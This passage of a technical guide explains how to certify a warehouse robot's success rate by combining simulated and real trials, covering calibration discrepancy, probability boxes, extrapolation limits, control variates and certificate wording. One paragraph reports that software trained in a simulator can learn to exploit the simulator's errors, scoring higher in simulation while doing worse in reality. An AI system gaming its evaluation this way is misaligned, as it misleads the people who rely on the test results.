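For the parcel that slipped 6 mm, a friction value that predicts 4 mm leaves a discrepancy of 2 mm, and one that predicts 5 mm leaves a discrepancy of 1 mm, so both fit perfectly. As O'Hagan points out, every setting has some discrepancy curve that makes the equation match reality, so even unlimited data would reveal only the sum of the prediction and the discrepancy. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable. The method divides the sum according to what the analyst assumed beforehand.

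In *Physical Parameter Calibration*, Li and Xiong (2022) applied their own method to the simple machine and compared the results with those of Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan. Every estimate in this table except the first uses 31 measurements, with effort between 0.2 and 4.

| Assumption about the discrepancy | Estimate of β (true value 0.650) |
| --- | --- |
| None, so take the closest-fitting line | 0.566 |
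| A smooth curve, as likely to be above zero as below | 0.535 |
| Averages zero over the whole range | 0.574 |
| Averages zero for efforts up to 1 | 0.629 |
| Zero and flat at zero effort, then increasingly negative | 0.641 |
| Averages exactly the right amount over the whole range | 0.650 |

The standard discrepancy term gave a worse central estimate than no term at all, though its margin was wider and so less misleading. The good estimates relied on knowing either that friction losses are negligible at low effort or that losses only reduce output. The result in the last row is out of reach in practice, because an analyst who knew the average loss exactly would have little need for the method.

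Li and Xiong had a similar problem with a falling ball. Their simulator had no air resistance, and the closest fit to the ball's path gave a gravitational acceleration of 7.41 instead of the true value of 10. When they assumed that the simulator was right on average during the first half-second, before the ball had picked up much speed, the estimate rose to about 8.9. That is still 11% too low, because there is some air resistance even then.

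*Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) uses several kinds of measurement at once to rely less on such assumptions. In the warehouse, grip force and slip both depend on friction, but a wrong assumption about soft bags would probably distort them in different proportions. The extra measurement helps only as far as the analyst can say how the two distortions are related, which is again an assumption. According to *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019), every calibration method requires the analyst to assume something about the form of the discrepancy in order to find the correct settings.

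A company that only wants predictions under conditions like those it has tested can mostly ignore this problem. Those predictions depend only on the sum of the two terms, which the data determine. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan found that with a discrepancy term, their predictions within the range of the data were correct even when the estimate of β was poor, and O'Hagan shows that these predictions improve as data are added. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) gives theoretical results that support this. The company could also bound the robot's success rate directly from paired trials, without using the equation.

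### Intervals and probability boxes

Some settings can't be calibrated because nobody has real measurements of them. Suppose the company knows only that the friction of the bins' floors is between 0.4 and 0.6. The simulated robot succeeds in 86% of picks at 0.4 and 94% at 0.6, and every value in between gives a result within that range. The buyer's 90% threshold also falls within it, so more simulated runs won't settle whether the robot meets it.

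In Roy and Oberkampf's 2011 framework, the analyst assigns a probability distribution to each quantity that varies, such as the position of a parcel, and an interval to each quantity that is fixed but unknown. The analyst doesn't assume that any value in the interval is more likely than another. Shaw and colleagues call the general approach probability bounds analysis.

The calculation has two loops. In the outer loop, the analyst chooses a friction value from the interval. In the inner loop, the simulator runs thousands of picks with that value, which gives one cumulative curve of placement errors. The analyst repeats this for many friction values and keeps the highest and lowest points of all the curves at each error size. These points form the edges of a probability box, or p-box. If the interval and the simulator are right, the true curve lies between the edges. The friction values need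 to include some from inside the interval, because the worst result may not occur at either end.

If a pick counts as a success when the parcel lands within 10 mm of its target, part of the box might look like this.

| Parcels landing within | Lower edge | Upper edge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 mm | 74% | 86% |
| 9 mm | 81% | 91% |
| 10 mm | 86% | 94% |
| 11 mm | 90% | 96% |

So far the box reflects only the unknown friction. Roy and Oberkampf widen it to allow for wrong physics, using the area between the simulated and real curves from the validation tests. If that area is 1 mm, they move each edge outwards by 1 mm. The lower edge at 10 mm takes the value it had at 9 mm, and the upper edge takes the value it had at 11 mm, so the success rate lies between 81% and 96%. They allow for numerical error in the same way. But the area is an average, so moving the edges by that amount doesn't guarantee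 that the real curve will fall inside the box.

The company can use the width of the box to decide where to spend money. Half an afternoon of dragging parcels across the bins with a spring balance might narrow the friction estimate to between 0.53 and 0.57. If success rises steadily with friction, the simulated rate would then lie between 91.2% and 92.8%, so uncertainty about friction alone would no longer put it below 90%. The simulator's other errors would remain. It overstated success by two percentage points in the paired trials, which is enough to bring the lower figure below 90%.

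### One distribution or bounds

Many Bayesian statisticians use probability for all uncertainty, whether it comes from variation or from ignorance. The *BACCO tutorial*, an introduction to the statistical analysis of simulators, takes this approach. On this view, a probability is how strongly someone should believe a claim, so friction can have a distribution even though it has only one true value.

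This view has practical advantages. The company's engineers almost certainly know more than the interval shows. For example, they may think 0.5 is much more likely than 0.4. The ends of the interval are judgements too, since nobody can be sure that 0.39 is impossible. And a buyer weighing the cost of a delay against the cost of broken goods needs a probability, which an interval doesn't supply.

If every friction value from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally likely and the success rate rises steadily with friction, a careful Bayesian would report that the robot has an even chance of meeting the criterion. Reporting only the average success rate of 90% would repeat the mistake in the earlier example of the slippery and rough film. The buyer wanted 95% confidence that the robot meets the criterion, so the Bayesian would withhold the certificate, as would an analyst who used bounds.

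The two camps disagree in closer cases. Suppose simulated success ranges from 89.8% to 94%. The bounds still include failing values. If all values in the range are equally likely, only 4.8% of the probability lies below 90%, so a Bayesian analyst could report 95.2% confidence and certify the robot. But if the analyst thought the lower half of the range was twice as likely as the upper half, the confidence would be 93.7% and the robot would fail. People who prefer bounds object that the verdict changed without any new measurement.

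Their objection is stronger when there are many unknown settings. If each of ten settings could raise or lower the success rate by up to one point, the bounds on the total are plus or minus ten points. If the analyst instead treats the ten errors as independent, with all values equally likely, they mostly offset each other, and the total falls within about 3.6 points of zero 95% of the time. This narrower range depends on the assumption that the errors are unrelated, which would be wrong if one supplier's faulty data sheet affected them all.

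Bounds have the opposite weakness. Rylko and colleagues warn that the range may become too wide to be useful if an analyst keeps adding uncertain settings. They add that experience suggests a few settings usually cause most of the uncertainty, and they propose using fewer than ten as a rule of thumb. In simpler cases they would treat every uncertainty as an interval, partly because people unused to statistics can easily misread a probabilistic result. They also report that the two approaches converge as the required reliability approaches certainty. In the close case, a buyer who wanted 99% confidence would refuse the robot under either method.

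The bounds are the better headline result for a certificate because the seller usually chooses the distribution and gains from a favourable one. The seller can still report a result based on a distribution, as long as the buyer sees how the verdict changes under other reasonable choices. If the threshold lies between the bounds and the setting is easy to measure, measuring it is more useful than arguing about its distribution.

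### Beyond the tested conditions

The discrepancy is hardest to estimate for conditions companies can't test, which is where they most want a simulator. O'Hagan's second example is an object in a hot medium that heats up and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator's equation has roughly the right shape but gets the cooling wrong. He fitted it to 91 measurements taken while the object was still heating and used it to predict the peak temperature. The prediction was 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6, but the real peak was 12.2. When the measurements extended past the peak, the estimate was much closer at 11.9, though its standard deviation of 0.08 was still far too small.

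A standard discrepancy term doesn't solve this. Far from the data it goes back to its starting assumption, as it did for the 5 kg parcel, so the prediction returns to the uncorrected simulator's. In the simple machine, with data only up to an effort of 4, the prediction was acceptable at 6 but got worse at higher efforts. More measurements below 4 did not help. Knowing the shape of the discrepancy does help, but extrapolation requires knowing it where there are no data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

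The EU-funded project Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation worked out how a helicopter maker might manage this problem. Flight tests of engine failures are dangerous, so manufacturers have good reason to simulate them. As Rylko and colleagues explain, the project distinguishes three domains:

- The domain of validation contains the tested conditions and everything between them.
- The domain of extrapolation is where the manufacturer wants to use the simulator without test data.
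- The domain of physical reality is where the simulator's physical laws still hold. Any extrapolation has to stay inside it.

A condition is "between" the tested ones only if it lies inside the domain of validation. If the testers plot the tested conditions as points on a graph, this domain is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Suppose the warehouse company has tested light parcels at slow and fast speeds but heavy parcels only at slow speed. The three points form a triangle, and a heavy parcel at fast speed lies outside it, even though the company has tested both that weight and that speed. Conditions inside the triangle may still be unsafe, since a gripper that suddenly fails above 2 kg could start failing between two tested points.

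The project permits extrapolation with only some simulators. Some parts of a helicopter model are just curves fitted to data, with no physical law behind them. Engineers may use these curves between tested points but not beyond them, because they have no sound way to estimate the error there. By that rule, a robot simulator learned entirely from recorded picks could not support claims about conditions outside the recordings.

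Even with a physical model, some errors are easier to extrapolate than others. If the uncertainty comes from an input such as air density, the engineer can run the simulator under the new conditions with high and low values to see how much the results change. An error in the physics has no comparable input to vary. Rylko and colleagues therefore want engineers to improve the model until any remaining disagreement with the tests is no larger than the combined uncertainty of the inputs, the measurements and the numerical method. They regard the input uncertainty as a good estimate of the total error outside the tested range only when the model meets this standard. They also suggest repeating the sensitivity analysis outside that range, because settings that hardly mattered within it may become important.

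The confidence ratio, which is the margin divided by the uncertainty, must then reach one of the project's four notional thresholds: 1.0, 1.1, 1.25 or, in the most critical cases, 1.4. The highest is slightly below the 1.5 safety factor that aircraft engineers apply to structural loads.

Suppose the simulator predicts that a 3 kg parcel, heavier than any the company has tested, will land 8 mm from its target. The limit is 10 mm, which leaves a margin of 2 mm. If the extrapolated uncertainty is 1.5 mm, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 1.33, enough for the third threshold but not the fourth. To reach 1.4, the company would need a margin of 2.1 mm, which would leave 0.6 mm beyond the uncertainty to cover anything the engineers had not thought of. If heavy bags sag in the grip and land 3 mm further off than predicted, that allowance is far too small. The threshold makes the company more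 cautious, but the engineers can't calculate how much allowance they need for an effect they haven't considered.

RISE's extrapolation from an 8-metre scaffold to a 24-metre one shows what makes such a step more convincing. Santandrea and colleagues explain that engineers also test the joints separately for looseness, stiffness and strength, and cut samples from real components to measure the material. The taller scaffold has the same joints and steel, and its main new risk is buckling, which the simulation already calculates and which often occurs in the shorter test. Few AI systems can be split into separately testable parts this easily, but a company extrapolating from one warehouse to another should at least be able to list what is new there.

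### When several simulators agree

A company without real data for some conditions might run the same picks in several simulators and compare the results. Suppose three simulators give success rates of 91%, 92% and 85%. The highest and lowest are seven points apart, so at least one simulator is off by 3.5 points or more, whatever the true rate is. The company can also use the comparison to choose which picks to test first in the real world, starting with those on which the simulators differ and a random sample of the rest.

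Agreement between simulators does not guarantee that they are accurate. If the three simulators all give about 91%, the real rate could still be 85%, because all three might treat soft bags as rigid blocks. Simulators often share more than their users realise, such as a physics engine, a friction table or a textbook approximation. The hovering objects that Kurtz and Castro described occurred in several robot simulators with the same shortcut in their contact equations, so comparing those simulators would not have revealed the fault.

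Suppose each simulator's error has a standard deviation of 3 points, and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging three simulators reduces the standard deviation to about 2.4 points, and averaging a thousand would reduce it only to 2.1, because averaging doesn't remove the error the simulators share. Real trials are the only way to find out how large that shared error is.

Agreement between simulators is still some evidence of accuracy when they have little in common. If one team derived its contact model from the mechanics of soft materials and another trained its model on recorded picks, the two are less likely to share an error than two versions of the same program. Shared errors are still possible, so the spread between simulators should serve as a minimum for the model uncertainty. A company that reported the spread as the whole uncertainty could make its result look more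 certain by adding near-copies of the same simulator.

### When the system under test changes

In Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation, the discrepancy depends on the conditions x. Testers set these conditions for a machine that only responds to effort, but a robot's software determines some of them, such as where the robot grips and how fast it moves. A new version of the software can therefore change the discrepancy even when the simulator, the parcels and the bins stay the same.

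Suppose the simulator is accurate when the gripper takes a parcel from above but overstates the success rate by 15 percentage points when the parcel is taken from the side. The old software gripped from the side in 10% of picks, so the simulator overstated its overall success rate by 1.5 points. The new software grips from the side in 60% of picks, which raises the overstatement to 9 points.

| | Old software | New software |
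| --- | --- | --- |
| Side grips | 10% | 60% |
| Simulated success | 91% | 95% |
| Overstatement | 1.5 points | 9 points |
| Real success | 89.5% | 86% |

The new version scores higher in the simulator but performs worse in the warehouse. If the company had subtracted the old discrepancy from the new score, it would have predicted 93.5% in the warehouse.

The shift toward side grips may not be an accident. Developers often train or select software in the same simulator that they later use to test it, and some systems learn to exploit its errors. The usual statistical method ignores this because, as mogp-emulator explains, analysts treat the discrepancy as unrelated to the simulator's output. That would mean actions with high simulated scores are no more likely than others to be overrated. But a friction value that is too high raises both the simulated score of side grips and the amount by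 which they are overrated, so software that looks for high scores will tend to find overrated actions.

The company can reduce the problem by recording the discrepancy for each kind of grip as well as for each kind of parcel. With those records, it could have predicted the 9 points from the new software's share of side grips before making any real picks. This works only for grips that the old software used often enough to measure, and only if the new software performs them in much the same way. When the new software grips a bag by its corner, which the old software never did, the company has no discrepancy to carry over and has to test that grip on real bags.

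## Combining simulated and real trials into a verdict

A company can use its real picks to correct its simulated results as well as to check them. The warehouse company has three results to combine. The real robot succeeded in 180 of the 200 paired picks, and the simulated robot in 184 of the same 200. The simulated robot also succeeded in 9,100 of 10,000 further picks drawn at random from the same conditions.

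The 10,000 runs alone would meet the buyer's criterion, as before. The real picks alone would not, because their lower bound is only 86.5%.

### The combined estimate

The paired picks show how well simulated results predict real ones. Of the 184 picks that succeeded in the simulator, 174 (94.6%) also succeeded in the warehouse. Of the 16 that failed in the simulator, 6 (37.5%) succeeded in the warehouse. If these rates hold for the 10,000 further runs, about 8,605 of the 9,100 simulated successes and 338 of the 900 simulated failures would succeed in the warehouse. The estimated real success rate is therefore 8,943 in 10,000, or 89.4%.

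Statisticians usually write the calculation like this:

combined estimate = real mean + weight × (simulated mean over the further runs − simulated mean over the pairs)

The simulated robot did slightly better on the paired picks (92%) than on the further ones (91%), so the paired picks were probably a little easier, and the real score of 90% is probably a little too high. The weight determines how much to subtract. A pick that succeeds in the simulator is 57 percentage points more likely to succeed in reality than one that fails there (94.6% − 37.5%), so one extra point of simulated success corresponds to about 0.57 points of real success. The best weight is slightly lower, 0.56, because the 10,000 runs also have sampling error.

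0.90 + 0.56 × (0.91 − 0.92) ≈ 0.894

The bracket contains only simulated results. If the simulator is too generous, it inflates both means, and the error cancels. The estimate is therefore right on average for any weight chosen in advance, however bad the simulator is. With a bad simulator, though, the estimate may be no more precise than one from the real picks alone, or even less precise.

This technique is called control variates, and it is much older than its use in robotics. The textbook version assumes that the analyst knows the simulated mean exactly. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to vehicles and robots, where the simulated mean is also an estimate. Prediction-powered inference, a newer method from machine learning, uses the same formula with a weight of 1. The proxy results can come from a simulator or from a language model that grades answers in place of a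 person. With a weight of 1, the estimate is 89%, the same as when the company subtracted the average discrepancy. A later version calculates the weight from the data, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes it a control-variate method too.

### Its variance and the lower bound

Luo and colleagues derive the best weight and the variance that results from it:

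weight = k/(k + n) × covariance of real and simulated results / variance of simulated results

variance of the estimate = (1/n) × (1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²) × variance of one real result

Here n is the number of pairs, k is the number of further simulated runs, and ρ is the correlation between paired results, which was 0.52 for the robot. A single real pick has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the variance of the estimate is 0.09/200 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.27), or about 0.00033. The standard error is the square root of this, 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.645 gives 3.0 points, so the lower bound is 86.4%.

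| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Lower 95% bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated runs alone | 91.0% | 0.3 points | 90.5%, for the simulator only |
| Real picks alone | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 86.5% |
| Combined, weight 1 | 89.0% | 2.0 points | 85.7% |
| Combined, weight 0.56 | 89.4% | 1.8 points | 86.4% |

The robot does not meet the criterion, although it would have passed on simulation alone. The simulated runs made the estimate more precise but also lowered it, so the bound barely changed. If the paired picks had been slightly harder, the correction would have raised the estimate instead, which is another reason for the company to choose its method before it sees the results.

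### What 10,000 simulated runs are worth

The company would need about 270 real picks to reach a standard error of 1.8 points without the simulator. The 10,000 simulated runs are therefore worth about 70 real picks. An unlimited number of simulated runs would raise that to only 73.

The correlation sets this limit because the simulator can account for only a share ρ² of the variation in the real results, here 27%. More simulator runs remove the part of the sampling error that comes from this share. The other 73% comes from things the simulator doesn't predict, and only real picks can average those out.

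| Correlation between paired results | Real picks that 10,000 runs replace, given 200 pairs |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 19 |
| 0.52 | 71 |
| 0.7 | 185 |
| 0.9 | 771 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

Randomness in the real picks also limits the correlation. Suppose the robot gets the same result only 95% of the time when the testers repeat a pick, as in the earlier example. Even a simulator that gave the exact probability of success for every pick would reach a correlation of only 0.85. At that correlation, the 200 pairs would be worth about 685 real picks.

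The gain matters little for the verdict on a robot this close to the threshold. With 200 real picks alone, a robot would need to score about 93.0% to get a lower bound of 90%, and with the simulated runs added, it would need a combined estimate of about 92.6%.

With a rough idea of the correlation from a pilot, a company can estimate how many pairs it will need before it starts testing. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) solves the variance formula for this number and illustrates the method with health survey data. In the earlier example of a robot that scores 91%, the company needed about 2,250 real picks without a simulator. With 10,000 simulated runs and a correlation of 0.52, it would need about 1,740 pairs.

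### What the estimate assumes

The correction works only if the pairs and the further runs both come from the population of picks that the certificate covers. Suppose the programmers fill the simulated bins less in the 10,000 further runs, and the simulated success rate rises to 94%. The combined estimate then rises from 89.4% to 91.1%, even though the robot is unchanged. A reader could not detect the mistake from the confidence interval.

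The company can avoid this by drawing all 10,200 picks from the warehouse's records at once and then choosing 200 of them at random for real trials. The picks should also be independent. If the testers run all 200 real trials on one afternoon with a slightly misaligned camera, the results share an error and contain less information than the formula assumes.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real test data often break these rules, because developers prefer to collect interesting or dangerous situations. An analyst who knows the chance of each situation being chosen can correct for this. The same applies to methods that choose real trials one by one to learn as much as possible from each. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests several such methods with a budget of 100 real trials, varying the camera viewpoint, table height and object position.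 These methods can be good at finding weaknesses, but the plain average of the trials they choose isn't an estimate of the robot's average performance.

Calculating the weight from the same pairs that it then corrects causes a subtler error. Mani and colleagues show that this slightly biases the estimate and tends to make the usual interval too narrow. They also show that, for normally distributed data, the simulator helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.07 for 200 pairs but 0.24 for 20. Below that, the error in the weight adds more uncertainty than the simulator removes.

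They fix this by splitting the pairs in half, calculating the weight on each half and applying it to the other. This raises the required correlation to 0.10 for 200 pairs and 0.35 for 20. The robot's correlation of 0.52 is high enough in all these cases, but a company with 20 pairs can hardly tell whether its true correlation is 0.2 or 0.7.

The normal approximation also adds some error, because the 200 picks include only 20 failures. For the real picks alone, an exact calculation gives a lower bound of 85.8% instead of 86.5%. The verdict on this robot doesn't change, but a company whose bound is barely above the threshold should use a method that is valid for small samples. The approximation is much worse for failures too rare to appear in the sample.

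### Savings on robots and vehicles

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested prediction-powered inference on a real robot arm. The arm had to pick up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. The team built a simulated copy of the arm, table and cameras, and made 3D models of about 120 real objects from photographs. They used 60 paired evaluations at a time and added simulated evaluations with up to 2,100 other objects.

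| Control program | Correlation | Real evaluations saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose model, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| The same model, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows differ only in whether the trials included one difficult starting position. The simulator reproduced the large effect of that position but not the smaller differences between the easy ones. A correlation measured under one set of conditions is therefore weak evidence of what it would be under another, even with the same robot and simulator.

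The variance formula predicts savings of almost half for the first program. Badithela and colleagues saved less, probably because they used a weight of 1 and intervals that are valid for any number of trials. They chose these stricter intervals because, when they used one simulator setting as "reality" for another, a control-variate method's intervals missed the true mean more often as they added simulated runs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also proposes small-sample intervals for robot tests. It calculates one interval for the correction from the pairs and another for the simulated mean, then adds the two.

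To raise the correlation, Badithela and colleagues gave the real and simulated control programs the same random seed. They also ran each simulated pick from 20 slightly different positions and averaged the scores. The warehouse company could copy the second step without any extra real picks, but it would have to treat the further runs in the same way.

Their experiment departs from the sampling assumption because the additional simulated objects came from a different collection. The team removed objects with no counterpart among the real ones, but the estimates would be too high if the remaining objects were easier to grasp.

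Luo and colleagues report a much larger reduction in the number of real trials needed for driving. They compared real drives with simulated reconstructions of the same drives, measuring the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections. Using 138 pairs and 781 additional simulated episodes, they got an estimate as precise as one from 807 real episodes. The correlation between the real and simulated measurements was 0.995. A correlation this high is easier to reach when the simulator starts from a recording of the scene it has to reproduce. The distance to other vehicles may also depend more on the scene than on the driving software. A test of new software that drives differently would probably show a lower correlation.

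They had far less success with a four-legged robot. They measured how far the robot's speed strayed from the command, and the simulated and real results had a correlation of only 0.07, so adding 400 simulated runs to 200 pairs made almost no difference to the estimate. They then trained a small program on 50 of the pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, enough for 145 pairs to give an estimate as precise as one from 200 real tests. But counting the 50 pairs used for training, the total would be 195, a saving of only five real tests. The program would be worth training only if the developers could reuse it for later estimates or train it on data they already had.

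Some reported savings are in simulations, not real trials. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues cut the number of required tests by more than half, but they did so by combining simulations in which other road users react to the car with less compute-intensive ones in which they don't. In one of the driving studies in *X4Val* (2026), a simulator also takes the place of real trials. These savings can help a developer with a large computing bill, but they give a buyer no evidence about the road.

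*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators to weight the real trials instead of trying to correct the simulators' bias. Before each real trial, a program uses predictions from a collection of simulators to bet on whether the result will be above or below the average so far. The bet is larger when the simulators predict a clear difference with little uncertainty, and simulators that predict badly have less influence on later bets. The final estimate is an average that weights each real result in proportion to its bet.

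Mahboob and colleagues tried the method on 119 real trials of an arm that moved a bucket to a target about 10 cm away. The simulators were simple probability distributions that did not model the arm. Most collections of simulators gave a smaller error than the plain average, especially after more trials, but a deliberately lopsided one did not. The program's winnings indicate whether the bets contain useful information. However, the researchers warn that the winnings are not the probability that the estimate is better, and a certificate needs a confidence bound. For now, the method is more useful for research than for a verdict.

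### How the error varies between conditions

An average success rate can hide a condition in which the simulator is badly wrong, as the soft bags showed. Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, estimate how the discrepancy is distributed across many conditions, which they call scenarios. In the warehouse, a scenario could be one of the 72 combinations of goods, fill level and lighting.

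Suppose that in one scenario the real robot succeeds in 20 of 25 picks (80%) and the simulated robot succeeds in 95%. The observed discrepancy is 15 points, but 25 picks are too few to estimate the real rate precisely. A 90% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 90%. The method uses the point in that interval furthest from the simulated result, so it records a discrepancy of 31 points. The analyst repeats this for every scenario and sorts the discrepancies from smallest to largest to form the quantile curve.

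Since each interval has a 10% chance of missing the real rate, some recorded discrepancies will be too small. The analyst corrects for this by reading the curve at a slightly higher position. If the intervals have confidence γ, the bound for a share τ of scenarios is the curve's value at γτ + (1 − γ). With 90% intervals, the bound for 90% of scenarios is the value at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.91. If that value is 35 points, the simulator should be off by no more than 35 points in about 90% of scenarios.

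The guarantee can cover a much smaller share of scenarios than intended, because it includes a correction for the limited number of scenarios tested. In their main example, with 235 scenarios, Lin and colleagues had to subtract about 10 percentage points, so a bound meant for 90% of scenarios is guaranteed only for 80%. The correction is roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of scenarios, so for 72 it would be nearly 20 points. The method also needs several real results in every scenario, and 25 in each of 72 scenarios would mean 1,800 real picks.

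Lin and colleagues demonstrated the method mainly on language models that imitate survey respondents, because real survey answers are plentiful. They compared four models with human answers to 235 questions from the World Values Survey, using about 450 to 500 people per question. GPT-4o had the most even curve, and all four models beat random answers on more than 80% of the questions. But every model was far off on some questions, which a single average would have hidden. With only 50 people per question, the bounds became much too cautious.

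For a certificate, the curve is most useful for showing how bad the worst tenth of scenarios may be, but it does not show which scenarios will be in that tenth next month. It is also valid only if new scenarios come from the same population as the tested ones, so it does not cover what happens when the warehouse starts to stock something new.

### Guarantees that end at another simulator

Control engineers have tried to account for the discrepancy when designing the robot's software. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) start with a simple mathematical model that predicts the robot's next position from its current position and command. The simulation-gap function gives an upper limit, for each position and command, on how far this prediction is from the true average result. They then design software that gets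 the robot to its target even if the model is wrong by the full limit at every step.

To find the function, Sangeerth and colleagues chose a grid of positions and tried every allowed command at each one. They repeated each step 1,000 times because the result varied by chance. They then fitted the smallest function that covered all the observed gaps, plus a margin for sampling error and for positions between the grid points.

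In the main test, a small wheeled robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Software designed with an older method, which ignored chance, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs, while the new software had no collisions in 1,000. The formal guarantee is weaker, because it covers only the average path and holds with a probability of about 96%.

All of those runs took place in simulation. The simple model ran in MATLAB, and the robot that stood in for reality ran in Gazebo. A second test, with a pendulum, used the simulator PyBullet. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator closely resembles reality and leave using real data to measure the gap to future work. Despite the title, the method has so far certified the step from a simple model to a detailed simulator. The step from there to a physical robot still needs the kind of validation described in the earlier sections.

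The method would be hard to extend to a real robot, because nobody could put a physical robot in thousands of positions and repeat every command 1,000 times. It also assumes that a small change in position has only a small effect on what happens next. That is reasonable for a robot rolling across a floor, but it would be false for a gripper if closing a millimetre further out made the parcel slip.

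### Accept, accept within limits, or withhold

A company should accept the whole claim only if the lower bound reaches the threshold and the tested conditions cover the conditions of use. The warehouse robot's lower bound is 86.4%, short of the required 90%, so the company has to withhold the certificate for the full catalogue. But it hasn't shown that the robot is below 90%, because the upper bound is about 92.4%. The verdict should make this clear, because more picks can settle whether the robot reaches 90%, while a robot already shown to fall short needs a better gripper.

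The company may still be able to certify part of the catalogue. In the earlier example, 40 of the 200 picks were soft bags, with eight false passes, and the other 160 were boxes, with two. Suppose another four bags and six boxes failed both in the simulator and in reality. The real robot then successfully picked 28 of the 40 bags (70%) and 152 of the 160 boxes (95%).

Suppose also that the company's plan named two possible claims, one for the whole catalogue and one for boxes alone. Two claims give a weak robot two chances to pass by luck, so the company divides its 5% risk of error and allows 2.5% for each. If the true success rate for boxes were exactly 90%, eight or fewer failures in 160 picks would occur about 1.7% of the time. This is below the 2.5% limit, so the claim for boxes passes. If the company had decided to assess boxes separately only after seeing the results, it would have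 to confirm the claim with new picks.

### How much margin to add

The confidence bound accounts only for sampling error. For the conditions the paired trials represent, the company doesn't need to deduct the simulator's discrepancy as well, because the real results have already corrected for it. The company still needs to allow for errors in the real results and for differences between the test and daily use.

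A single scoring error could change the verdict for boxes. If a second scorer watched the recordings and found one more dropped box, there would be nine failures instead of eight. If the true success rate were 90%, the probability of nine or fewer failures would be 3.6%, which is above the 2.5% limit, so the company would have to withhold the certificate. A sensible rule is to treat every result the two scorers dispute as a failure and accept the claim only if it still passes. With 20 failures in 400 boxes, the success rate would again be 95%, but the claim would still pass with up to eight more failures.

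The company can handle a changing mix of goods by calculating the result for the worst mix it expects. If the robot succeeds with 70% of bags and 95% of boxes, it would succeed in 90% of picks when a fifth of the goods are bags, but in only 82.5% when half are. An allowance based on the average month would be too small for a month with more bags, such as December.

For conditions with no real trials, the company has no good way to choose a margin. It can use the previous section's bounds for unknown settings and safety ratios for extrapolation, but both depend on the simulator having the right physics. Running a few real picks in those conditions is better than using a larger margin. If that isn't practical, the company should leave those conditions out of the certificate.

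### What the statement must name

A reader who didn't attend the tests should be able to tell from the statement what the company tested and what it assumed. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents that control physical systems, recommends that reports state how many paired real trials exist, if any. That is a good minimum, because most published results for the robot programs the review covers come from simulation alone.

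| Item | Entry for the warehouse robot |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | At least 90% of picks succeed, with the 5% risk of error divided between two claims |
| Verdict | Accepted for rigid boxes if rescoring finds no further failure; withheld for the full catalogue, because the evidence is insufficient |
| Versions | Robot software, gripper, camera, simulator and scoring program |
| Conditions | Goods, fill levels, lighting and pace, with the number of real picks in each |
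| Real evidence | 200 paired picks, drawn at random, with the full table of agreements and disagreements for boxes and bags |
| Simulated evidence | 10,000 further runs from the same conditions, the weight, and how the company chose it |
| Untested assumptions | The supplier keeps using the same film; the gripper's pads don't wear noticeably; boxes in other warehouses are similar |
| Expiry | A date, and the changes that end the certificate sooner |

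The untested assumptions are the easiest item to leave out, because nobody has a number for them. The buyer can also contribute most to this item. The warehouse manager, for example, may know that the film supplier changes every spring.

The statement should also not confuse different kinds of confidence. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes confidence in an estimate of real performance, the probability that simulated and real tests would give the same verdict, and the maturity of the testing process. The warehouse simulator agrees with reality on 92% of picks, but that doesn't give the company 92% confidence in its verdict. To estimate how often the verdicts agree, the company would need both simulated and real results for many robots or software versions. The survey recommends including cases close to the threshold, where a small discrepancy can change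 the verdict.

### When to test again

What the company has to repeat after a change depends on whether the change affects the real results, the simulated results or the match between the test conditions and daily use.

| Change | What the company should do |
| --- | --- |
| New robot software, including a retrained neural network | Make new paired picks, drawn at random |
| New version of the simulator | Rerun the recorded bins and the further picks; make no new real picks unless the programmers tuned the new version on those bins |
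| New scoring rule | Rescore the recordings and the simulated runs by the new rule |
| More bags or fewer boxes than before | Recalculate the average from the results for each group |
| New goods, packaging or lighting | Make paired picks under the new conditions |
| Worn gripper pads or a replacement camera | Make a small random sample of real picks, and a full set if the success rate has dropped |

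The company can check a new simulator version without repeating the real picks only if the testers recorded the paired picks in enough detail to recreate them in the simulator. The 180 real successes then remain valid, and the company needs only computing time to find the new correlation and weight.

New robot software changes both the simulated and the real pick in every pair, so the company has to collect new pairs. New versions may come out every few weeks, so it should decide in advance how many pairs each release needs. For a small update, it could make 50 paired picks and compare the results with the old ones. Fifty picks can reveal a drop from 95% to 75%, but they can easily miss a drop to 90%. If the system met the certificate's requirement by only a thin margin, every release therefore needs the full number of picks.

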